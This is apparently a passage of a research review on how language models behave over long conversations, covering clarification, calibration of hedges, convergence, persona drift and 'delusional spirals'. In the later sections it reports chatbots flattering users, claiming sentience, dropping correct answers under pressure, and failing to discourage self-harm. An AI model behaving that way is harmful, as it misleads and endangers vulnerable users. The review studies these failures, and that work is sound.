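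A well-chosen question can still help after the model has gone wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a traveller who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that takes this to mean before 6 p.m. Every flight it suggests from then on will be wrong, however many other preferences it learns. When the user rejects a suggestion, their method estimates which earlier interpretation most likely ruled out what the user wanted. It then keeps that interpretation, drops it, or asks the user to confirm it, depending on how strong the evidence is. This cut the average number of extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative they tested.

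### Do newer models still get lost?

Recent models are still much less accurate when requests arrive in pieces, although some now handle this well in coding. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 problems adapted from Laban and colleagues. They scored only the final response, so a lucky early answer didn't count. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the request came in one message to 55.4% when it came in pieces.

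These are the results for four of the newer models. "Extra questions" means the simulated user also asked two questions that didn't change the task.

| | Code, one message | Code, in pieces | Code, extra questions | Database, in pieces | Tool calls, in pieces | Arithmetic, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 92% | 43% | 41% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 68% | 42% | 38% | 73% |
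| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 90% | 36% | 38% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 58% | 42% | 51% | 65% |

Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems. That similarity looks more like the result of a shared tendency, or some feature of the test, than of each model failing independently. Further training raised one of the five, Gemma 4, to 64%, so those scores aren't a hard limit.

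Across all eight models and four tasks, the extra questions, which the user asked and the model answered, lowered accuracy by another 4.43 points. In one problem about buying onions, the user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation and why it matters. The model has to give two explanations before it has received the rest of the problem, and those explanations stay in the conversation. This may be why accuracy fell, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

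Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change and then reject it, which left accuracy 8.1 points lower than with no proposal. In one case, a worker earned $0.80 per task, the user suggested $0.90 and then withdrew the suggestion, and GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway. Among answers that became wrong after a rejected proposal, 60% contained the rejected content. The researchers think that models treat something as still in force because it was mentioned. A model's own early guess could cause errors in the same way. But a proposal and rejection within a single message also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, so this confusion doesn't depend on a long conversation.

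*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) likewise found that performance dropped substantially across model families when simulated users revealed, revised or redirected their requests over several turns.

### An early answer as a warning sign

Laban and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of how well an early answer predicts failure. In a sample with equal numbers of code and arithmetic conversations from their earliest and latest groups, the early group would make up 66% of the failures and 32% of the successes, a likelihood ratio of about 2. If 20% of all conversations failed, one with an early answer would have a 34% chance of failing.

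The true figure is probably lower, because of how the early and late groups were formed. It also applies only to tasks where models vary in when they answer. On the four tasks where they usually answered on the first turn, an early answer is almost no help in predicting which conversations will fail.

Early assertion probably causes less harm than the scores by timing suggest. Deletion experiments show that a model's earlier replies do real harm, but these experiments remove every reply, not just the premature answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that modelled waiting closed about 40% of the gap. That figure is only a rough guide to the effect of waiting, because the same stage also trained the final answers and left the model waiting too long. The rest of the gap closed when the model learned to make better use of a conversation it had already had.

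The harm is clearest when a wrong guess stays in the conversation unchallenged. In the boiler example, checking whether the tenant ever confirmed being the only person on the lease would therefore be more useful than noting how soon the model wrote its first draft.

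## Do hedges and stated confidence follow the evidence from turn to turn?

Hedges and stated confidence follow the evidence only loosely. Models often state a claim without hedging even when they would give a different answer if asked again, and their confidence can rise or fall after a message that contains no new information.

The question share can't show whether a model's confidence follows the evidence, because it gives every assertion the same weight. If a model asks a tenant one question and makes ten statements, its share is 1/11, or 0.09, whether the statements are flat ("the landlord has 14 days") or hedged ("the landlord probably has 14 days"). Researchers can score each assertion's decisiveness from 0 to 1 and report the average alongside the share. Combining the two into one number would be less clear, because either more hedging or more questions would raise it.

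### Scoring how firmly a model asserts

The simplest method is to count words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". It skips a word that comes shortly after a negation such as "not", so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. But "the landlord may enter after giving notice" would count as hedged, even though "may" expresses permission here, not doubt.

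For *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had coders rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings. They then used it to score explanations that a model had written while judging whether political claims were true. The correlation between assertiveness and the model's certainty was only 0.3.

They call this certainty "internal", but it was a number that the model stated when asked, which they then rescaled. The result therefore shows a mismatch between two of the model's outputs. In a follow-up survey of 467 people, the correlation between certainty and perceived assertiveness was 0.15. It was low partly because GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation to sound more and less assertive while the certainty score stayed the same. But even among the original explanations, the correlation was only 0.19.

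Later researchers compared wording with how consistently a model gives the same answer. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had a second model pick out each assertion in an answer and rate its decisiveness. They sampled 20 more answers to the same question and used the share that agreed with the assertion as the model's confidence in it. An answer's faithfulness is

F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

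Suppose a model states without hedging that the landlord must repair the boiler and has 14 days to do it. If 90% of the new answers agree with the first claim and 40% with the second, F is 1 − (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65.

Liu, Yona and colleagues averaged these scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which means a model that stated everything flatly would score 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Their wording was often almost completely decisive even when their answers varied a lot.

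Choosing the best of several prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. However, a model that gave every claim the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score about 0.75 without tracking its confidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hedging more everywhere. In support of this, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across prompts and sets of questions was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) goes beyond prompting and trains a model on answers whose hedges match its confidence.

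A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way, such as writing "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, again by resampling answers. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 26 on questions from other datasets.

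Most of the models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from including "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A change from "probably" to a flat statement may therefore be some evidence about a model's confidence, but a change from "possibly" to "probably" is much weaker evidence. Either change is harder to interpret if the subject has changed too.

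Readers also interpret hedges imprecisely. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Asking the model for a number doesn't solve the problem, because stated numbers were the worst calibrated measure on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that models gave to each option were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, then worded hedges.

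*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and strengthen claims to persuade. In the essays from *Saying More Than They Know*, models used hedges tied to evidence at a rate between those of human experts and non-experts, and added extra performed hedges. The prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so their usual mix of hedges may differ.

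### Calibration at each turn

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in six of them and gets three of those right, and it is 60% confident in the other four and gets three of those right. Its accuracy is 50% in the first group and 75% in the second, so confidence and accuracy differ by 40 and 15 points, and ECE is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the error.

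A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60% has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, the same as guessing.

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ECE@T, which is ECE calculated only from the answers at turn T. Combining turns can hide large errors. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 70% confidence on turn 1 and get 90 right, then give 100 more at 70% on turn 2 and get 50 right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the combined ECE is zero even though each turn is off by 20 points.

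Their experiment tested how persuasion affects calibration. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave short answers to factual questions, and a simulated user then challenged them with one of eight messages. Most of the messages, such as "Are you certain about that?" and "Most people would disagree with this", contained no facts. One suggested a different answer. The researchers measured confidence mainly by answer likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of its answer.

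Llama-3.1-8B became overconfident by the second turn. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.4 points on the first turn to 26.4 on the second for trivia questions, and from 7.3 to 21.6 for science questions. On average across three sets of questions, in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Averaged over several confidence measures, ECE rose by only 2.9 points for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 10.1 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

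Zhang, Li and colleagues corrected the scores with MTCal, a small network that uses the model's hidden states to estimate the chance that an answer is right. It is trained to predict the accuracy of a group of answers from the same turn with similar likelihoods. MTCal cut Llama's second-turn ECE on trivia from 26.4 points to 2.3, while a version trained on all turns together lowered it only to 21.3. Most of the reduction therefore came from calibrating each turn separately.

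MTCal corrects a score that the operator sees but does not change the model's wording. It needs access to hidden states and training examples with known answers. In one example, a model names Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal's estimate is 65%. The user objects twice without giving a reason, and the model repeats its answer each time. The estimate rises to 69% and then 75%. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, who was never king, the estimate drops to 44%.

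The user had given no evidence for Henry IV, but the increase may still be reasonable. If a model keeps right answers under objection more often than wrong ones, then keeping an answer is some evidence that it is right. The strength of that evidence depends on the model and the kind of pressure, so a correction trained on one set of challenges may not work for another.

### When the user supplies real information

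*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence changes when it should, whereas persuasion tests whether it changes when it shouldn't. One model gave hints about a secret object or city until another guessed correctly and judged that no other answer fitted. The researchers kept these conversations fixed and had four Llama and Qwen models guess after each hint.

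Their measure, InfoECE, groups guesses by how many of the hints the model has seen, as a fraction of the total:

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

B is the number of groups. If accuracy goes from 10% to 30% to 80% while confidence goes from 70% to 75% to 85%, the gaps are 60, 45 and 5 points, and InfoECE is about 37. The score is poor even though confidence rises with every hint. A good score also doesn't guarantee that confidence rises within each conversation.

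Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore measured the rise separately with Kendall's tau. This is the difference between the number of pairs of turns in a conversation where confidence rose and the number where it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means confidence rose from each turn to the next.

They also replaced a hint with an empty exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes.") to check whether confidence was responding to the hints or just to the length of the conversation. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on the city game. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. P(Sufficient) is the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether the information so far makes its answer the only correct one.

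| Measure | InfoECE | Tau | Confidence before | After an empty exchange | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.5 | 0.17 | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Agreement across samples | 56.9 | 0.03 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |

Stated confidence responded to evidence here. It rose by 12.5 points after a real hint, and the small rise after an empty exchange could be due to chance. But it was far too high throughout, since the model's guesses were right only 18.6% of the time on average. P(Sufficient) was much closer to the truth. It is also the measure most relevant to clarifying questions, because a model that lacks the information to settle on one answer has a reason to ask.

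Confidence followed the evidence less consistently in the other models. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 9.3 points after a real hint. With Qwen2.5-72B, P(True) rose by 14.6 points after an empty exchange, and P(Sufficient) fell by similar amounts after a real hint (13.0 points) and an empty exchange (11.8).

Stated confidence also depended on how the evidence was presented. When Llama-3.1-70B read the city clues in one summary instead of a conversation, its average rose from 80.6% to 87.7% without a matching gain in accuracy.

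### Four measures of the same conversation

A user's challenge can contain both an objection and a new answer, and either might change the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what the user does (re-ask, agree or object) from any answer the user supplies. In the boiler example, "That's wrong" is only an objection, while "That's wrong, it's 28 days" also gives the model an answer to repeat.

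In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then sent different second messages after the same first answers.

| Second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asks | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| Gives a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
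| Objects, gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |

When the user challenged the model, the answer they supplied had most of the effect, whether it was right or wrong. An objection without an answer made the model abandon 71 right answers and correct only 12 wrong ones. (Most of the 15 right answers that seemed to become wrong after a correction were scoring errors.) Whether the user hedged made little difference. "I think it's" followed by the right answer worked about as well as other ways of supplying it, while "I think you might be off" rarely helped.

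This pattern also held on other models. In every full-size comparison that Tran kept, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as re-asking or agreeing did.

All 81 wrong answers persisted after one re-ask. Re-asking up to the fifth turn corrected two. Starting a fresh chat corrected none, but that is weak evidence, because Tran had the model always choose its most likely next word, so it would be expected to give much the same answer again. Giving the model the option to abstain didn't single out the errors well, because it abstained on 94% of them but also on 62% of the answers it had got right. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

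Tran compared four measures of confidence on these conversations: stated confidence, answer likelihood, P(True) and a linear probe. Tran trained the probe on the hidden states of first-turn answers to predict whether those answers were right, then kept its weights fixed for later turns. The table shows the average change from the first turn to the second, in percentage points.

| Second message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
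|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asks | −2.5 | −10 | +14 | +1 | +15 |
| Agrees | −3 | −10 | +14 | 0 | +15 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | −15 | −17 | +2 | −26 | −3 |
| Objects, gives the right answer | +25 | −15 | +9 | 0 | +17 |

Stated confidence fell every time, even when accuracy rose by 25 points, so it seems to have followed the number of turns rather than the evidence. Answer likelihood rose when the user only repeated the question. Tran interprets this likelihood as a measure of fluency, because an answer already in the conversation is easy to repeat.

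P(True) changed mainly after contradiction. It fell by 85 points when the model dropped a right answer for a wrong one the user had given. It barely moved when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked again, but the probe rose by 38 points on those same answers. The probe also rose by 64 points when the model adopted the right answer. A measure of truth should have risen only when the model adopted the right answer, so Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracked the answer the model kept.

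The choice of confidence measure can also determine whether calibration appears to improve or worsen. After the user objected and gave a wrong answer, the expected calibration error of stated confidence fell from 49.7 points to 37.5, while that of answer likelihood rose from 23.0 to 41.1. The apparent improvement was misleading, because stated confidence was still about 30 points below accuracy on average.

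Zhang, Li and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model, also on trivia questions. The ECE of its stated confidence rose from 43.6 to 58.2 points. The two studies used different challenges and probably asked for confidence in different ways. A trend in stated confidence may therefore depend as much on how researchers elicit it as on the model.

### Which results hold on other models

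The fall in stated confidence appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B, on all six of that model's question sets. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages, and Qwen2.5-3B's and Qwen2.5-14B's rose slightly when the user agreed.

In a later check of four more models, answer likelihood still rose after a re-ask in all but Mistral-7B, and P(True) changed by at most 3 points. These two results therefore hold more generally across models than the fall in stated confidence.

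The probe result is the weakest because Tran trained each probe on the same questions used to test it. Probe scores rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and question set. But the Qwen2.5-7B probe classified its training answers perfectly, so its scores for wrong answers must have started very low and had little room to fall.

Tran then tested probes on questions they had not seen. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for persistent errors still rose by 32 points after a re-ask. With Llama-3-8B, it rose by 20. The rise for Qwen2-7B was small enough to be chance, and the scores for Mistral-7B and Phi-4 fell. Qwen2.5-14B's fell after a re-ask and rose after agreement. So the claim that the probe follows persistence has good support on one model and some on a second. (How other probes behave across turns is a separate question.)

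The hypotheses Tran set before running the study also failed. Tran predicted that misleading persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's score, but stated confidence fell. Tran also predicted that the probe would predict second-turn accuracy better than stated confidence did, but its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the published results are therefore exploratory, and they come from short factual answers by fairly small open models.

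### Evidence, persistence or fluency?

Confidence can also rise because a model has committed to a position. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models' average stated chance of winning rose from 72.9% to 83.3% during a debate, although the two sides' chances should average 50%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that the odds were even, the average still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

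Repetition can also make wording firmer. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models could gradually weaken expressions of uncertainty as they paraphrased a text repeatedly, even though its meaning stayed similar. Something similar could happen when a model restates its own answer over several turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found more hedging in early turns than in late ones, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the model is learning during the conversation.

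None of these experiments tracked a model's hedges through ordinary conversations while also recording what it had learned. The indirect evidence suggests that more confident wording is weak evidence of better information unless new information has arrived, since persistence and fluency can both raise confidence without it. It helps to check what came between the hedged statement and the flat one. If the model first writes that the landlord "probably" has 14 days and later drops "probably", it matters whether the tenant pasted in the relevant rule or only said thanks.

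A model that becomes more confident after the tenant supplies an answer may just be repeating that answer. This is a problem when the question is about the legal deadline, because the tenant could easily be wrong, and Tran's model readily adopted wrong answers. It is much less of a problem when the question is whether the tenant wants a repair or a new boiler, which the tenant knows best.

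## Do long conversations make a model repeat itself and stop asking?

Conversations between language models often become repetitive, and some long conversations with people push a model into behaviour its developers didn't want. Whether models also ask fewer questions is much less clear. The usual measures of repetition and drift don't include question counts, and the closest available evidence, from debates between models, suggests that the share of questions could even rise.

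### Training and conversation can both narrow what a model writes

Mode collapse is a narrowing of the range of outputs a model produces, and training can cause it. If a hundred tenants each open a new chat and ask for a letter about a boiler, nearly all the letters might start with the same sentence because the model's range was already narrow. Replies can also become more alike within one conversation, which researchers often call convergence. The tenth draft of one tenant's letter might almost repeat the ninth, although nobody has retrained the model.

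Training can't easily explain a change from turn to turn. If it had only narrowed a model's replies towards direct answers, the model's question share would be low from the start and stay flat. Convergence within the conversation could change the share over time.

Earlier researchers had found that models lose variety when developers train them on text that models wrote. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loss and the loss of variety in long conversations between models may reinforce each other. If the training text came from such conversations, it may have lost variety before training began.

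### Two models in a loop

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) connected two older base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, which continue text and have had no training as assistants. Each model received only the other's last output and continued it with at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The 50 conversations started with sentences from novels, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a chatbot, and each ran for 25 turns, with both models writing once per turn.

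They read the conversations and judged that 35 of the 50 had converged on the same or similar text. One started with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and ended in a string of sentences like "I like to go to the local library." The other 15 never converged, though some drifted off the subject or suddenly switched to computer code.

Maiti and colleagues also measured the difference between consecutive outputs by their shared words, shared phrases, coherence and the distance between their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. A conversation counted as converged if the distance stayed below a cut-off for three outputs in a row. The researchers set the cut-offs against conversations they had labelled by hand, so this rule is not an independent check on the 35.

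These models fell into loops without any preference training, so looping doesn't require it. But the experiment is weak evidence about long conversations, because neither model could see anything before the last output. With so little context, repeating that output may have been the easiest continuation.

None of the four measures counts questions or hedges, so any link to the question share is an inference. Repetition fixes the share at whatever value the repeated text has. The loop about the library has a share of 0, while a loop of "Where do you like to go?" would have a share of 1.

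### A thousand rounds with nothing to discuss

Kong and colleagues ran three conversations with each of five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each conversation, three copies of the same model talked for 1,000 rounds without being given a subject or task. The copies could see recent messages and search a memory of older ones.

They computed an embedding for every block of ten rounds and compared it with the first block:

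D(t) = 1 − cos(e_t, e_1)

Here e_t is the embedding of block t, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. D averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, so the models had moved only a modest distance from where they began, while their vocabulary kept growing. Kong and colleagues call this pattern of new words with little new meaning "semantic collapse".

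A small distance from the start is weak evidence of collapse on its own, because a varied conversation on one subject could also stay close to its start. The researchers therefore also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different meanings a text contains for its length. The score fell slightly between the early and late rounds, by 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). In a separate comparison using six Reddit discussions, people scored 0.313 higher than models writing on the same subjects. Most of the models' narrowness was probably present early on rather than building up over hundreds of rounds.

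None of 13 interventions reliably made the conversations more varied. Raising Phi-4's randomness setting from 0 to 2 made it use about 36 times as many different words but cut its average D from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ, but only because the model repeated different nonsense in each one. A single model responding to its own output levelled off in a similar way, so convergence doesn't require a second model.

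Kong and colleagues looked for a questioning style rather than counting questions. They averaged the differences between the embeddings of paired opposite terms, such as "ask" and "state" or "curious" and "certain", to get a direction from stating to questioning. All four models they tested moved towards questioning between the first 30 rounds and the last 30.

The questioning score could rise without the model asking more questions, because text about hypotheses and investigations would also count as questioning. Still, if convergence usually replaced questions with assertions, we would expect the score to fall. We also can't tell from this measure whether hedges became rarer.

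### Debates that turned into thanks

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* comes closest to counting questions. In it, models debated 20 subjects, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, mostly for 20 turns. Each model debated a copy of itself, and many also debated other models.

An attractor is a set of states that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The best-known example in language models is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025, which copies of Claude Opus 4 often reached when they talked to each other. In more than 90% of these conversations, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

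To look for attractors in the debates, the researchers embedded each model's final replies and subtracted the average embedding for each subject. They then calculated a separation score for each model: the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own final replies. They took any score above 1 as a sign that a model's final replies occupied their own region of the embedding space, and the scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

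However, this formula cannot give a score below 1, and two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated debates, which ended in similar places, and the models' distinct styles are better evidence for attractors. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself much more than the others.

Settling into a style didn't always reduce variety. Between the first turn and the last, replies on different subjects became more alike for three models and less alike for five. When two different models debated, their final replies were 23.6% closer together on average than when each had debated itself, but the results ranged from 68.0% closer to slightly further apart.

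Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated the messages for hedging, and the average fell from 0.387 in the first three turns to 0.098 in the last three. This doesn't necessarily mean the models grew more confident, because a separate rating of how firmly messages committed to their claims also fell in four of six models. Many debates had turned into exchanges of praise, which contain few claims to hedge. In one about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini ended up thanking its partner for "such a meaningful conversation".

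GPT-OSS-20B also estimated how much of each message was assertive, directive or expressive. Directives include requests and challenges as well as questions, so dividing directives by directives plus assertives gives the share of questions we would get if every directive were a question. The last two columns show this ratio, which I calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Assertive, early | Assertive, late | Directive, early | Directive, late | Highest question share, early | Highest question share, late |
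|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.795 | 0.392 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.854 | 0.463 | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.844 | 0.615 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.737 | 0.764 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron | 0.770 | 0.653 | 0.093 | 0.148 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.827 | 0.490 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

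This upper limit rose for five of the six models, largely because thanks and praise replaced assertions. The true share could still have fallen if the late directives were mostly requests. But assertions became rarer in those five models, so these debates don't fit the simple idea that models assert more as a conversation converges. The debates also had no user with a task, so the models lacked the main reason to ask a clarifying question.

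### Getting stuck on a question

A conversation can also converge on questions. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku kept turning from the ban to the state of the discussion, once asking whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini Flash Lite praised the observation and began commenting on the discussion too. The debate only became more abstract, even though checking whether an agreement is real sounds like good conversational grounding.

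Something similar could happen with the tenant. Suppose the model's first reply has two questions and eight assertions, a question share of 0.2. Later, it responds to every message with one sentence about the new draft and "Does this say what you want?", which raises the share to 0.5. But a repeated question is useful only if the answer could change what the model does next. A tenant who skims the letters will keep answering yes, and the model will never find out who is on the lease.

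Repetition can also be a good sign. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's card experiment, the students' repeated use of "the ice skater" showed that they understood each other, but a measure of shared words could record it as convergence. To tell this kind of repetition from a loop, we need to know whether the speakers can still respond to something new. In the boiler conversation, the arrival of the tenant's sister would be a good test.

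### Drifting away from the assistant

A model can also change character during a conversation without repeating itself. Researchers call this change persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured it inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role. They also had it answer the same questions as its normal self. For each role, they discarded the answers in which the model didn't take on the role well enough, then averaged the hidden states from a middle layer over the rest. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

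axis = average as the assistant − average over the other roles

A reply's position on the axis shows how closely the model's hidden states resemble those of its usual assistant character. Steering models away from the assistant end made them claim more often to be a person or some other being. Steering them towards it made them less likely to obey prompts that used a role to obtain harmful answers. The direction therefore affects behaviour as well as describing style, but these results don't settle whether internal directions keep their meaning over a long conversation.

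Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This was true of all three tested models, whichever of three models played the user.

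The number of turns may matter less than what the user has just said. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away from it. This suggests a model could return to its usual character when the user returns to an ordinary task.

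Position on the axis doesn't measure how often a model asks questions or hedges, and drift could raise or lower the share of questions. A model that stops acting as an assistant might stop checking what the user needs, but assistants rarely ask clarifying questions anyway, and a model acting as a confidant might ask more. There is slightly better reason to expect fewer hedges, because one of the messages that led to drift began "You're still hedging". But the model would then be hedging less because the user had complained, not because it had learned anything.

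Lu and colleagues also tried to limit drift by adjusting hidden states whenever they fell too far from the assistant end. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers to role-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on ability tests. Counting clarifying questions with and without this limit would show whether drift affects how often a model asks them.

### Delusional spirals

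In some troubling long conversations, a chatbot appears to have reinforced a person's beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that the chats had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The messages were spread over 4,761 conversations with a median length of only 14 messages, so a spiral could continue through many separate chats. Measuring the share of questions within each chat could miss a change that took months.

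The researchers defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots did and had a language model apply them. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed moderately well with people's (a kappa of 0.566). The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.

None of the codes covers questions or hedges, but one covers a form of conversational grounding. In 36.3% of its messages, the chatbot summarised what the user had said in a way that signalled understanding. The researchers class this as sycophancy, a category for behaviour aimed at agreeing with, affirming or elevating the user or their ideas. But Clark and Schaefer count paraphrasing among the stronger kinds of evidence that a listener has understood. A chatbot could therefore understand that a user believes they have invented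 faster-than-light travel and still agree with them. Such agreement lacks factual support, which a clarifying question about what the user meant would do little to supply.

Moore and colleagues also give an example in which the chatbot asks whether to explore the user's idea "more deeply" and then calls the idea a "huge potential angle". This raises the question count, but the chatbot is offering to continue, not trying to check anything.

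In the study, conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already attached to a chatbot may talk longer and prompt more of these messages. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how unusual these conversations were.

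### The same messages with more history

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of earlier messages more directly, using transcripts from 18 of these users. It took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. For each reply, the model saw the original conversation up to that point, never its own earlier replies. Another model then scored the new replies on 16 of the original chatbot behaviours.

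All the newer models did better than the original chatbots on four of the five groups of behaviours. For instance, the rate of delusional behaviours, such as claiming sentience or endorsing a delusion, was 86.2% in the original replies and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. The researchers had picked harmful stretches of conversation, so new replies were likely to look better whichever model wrote them. This effect may account for about half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement.

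In a further test, the researchers added up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Some of the increase could be due to differences between the conversations compared, because only long ones had that many earlier messages.

The added history also contained more bad replies for the model to imitate. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared, and found that 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly bonding by about 6. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

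These 16 behaviours don't include asking or hedging, so we can only guess whether the longer history also made models ask less. To test this with the same method, researchers could give a model the same underspecified request with and without the preceding 350 messages, and count how often it asks what the user means. They would need some histories that already make the user's meaning clear and some that don't.

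## Does a model register doubt internally that it does not voice?

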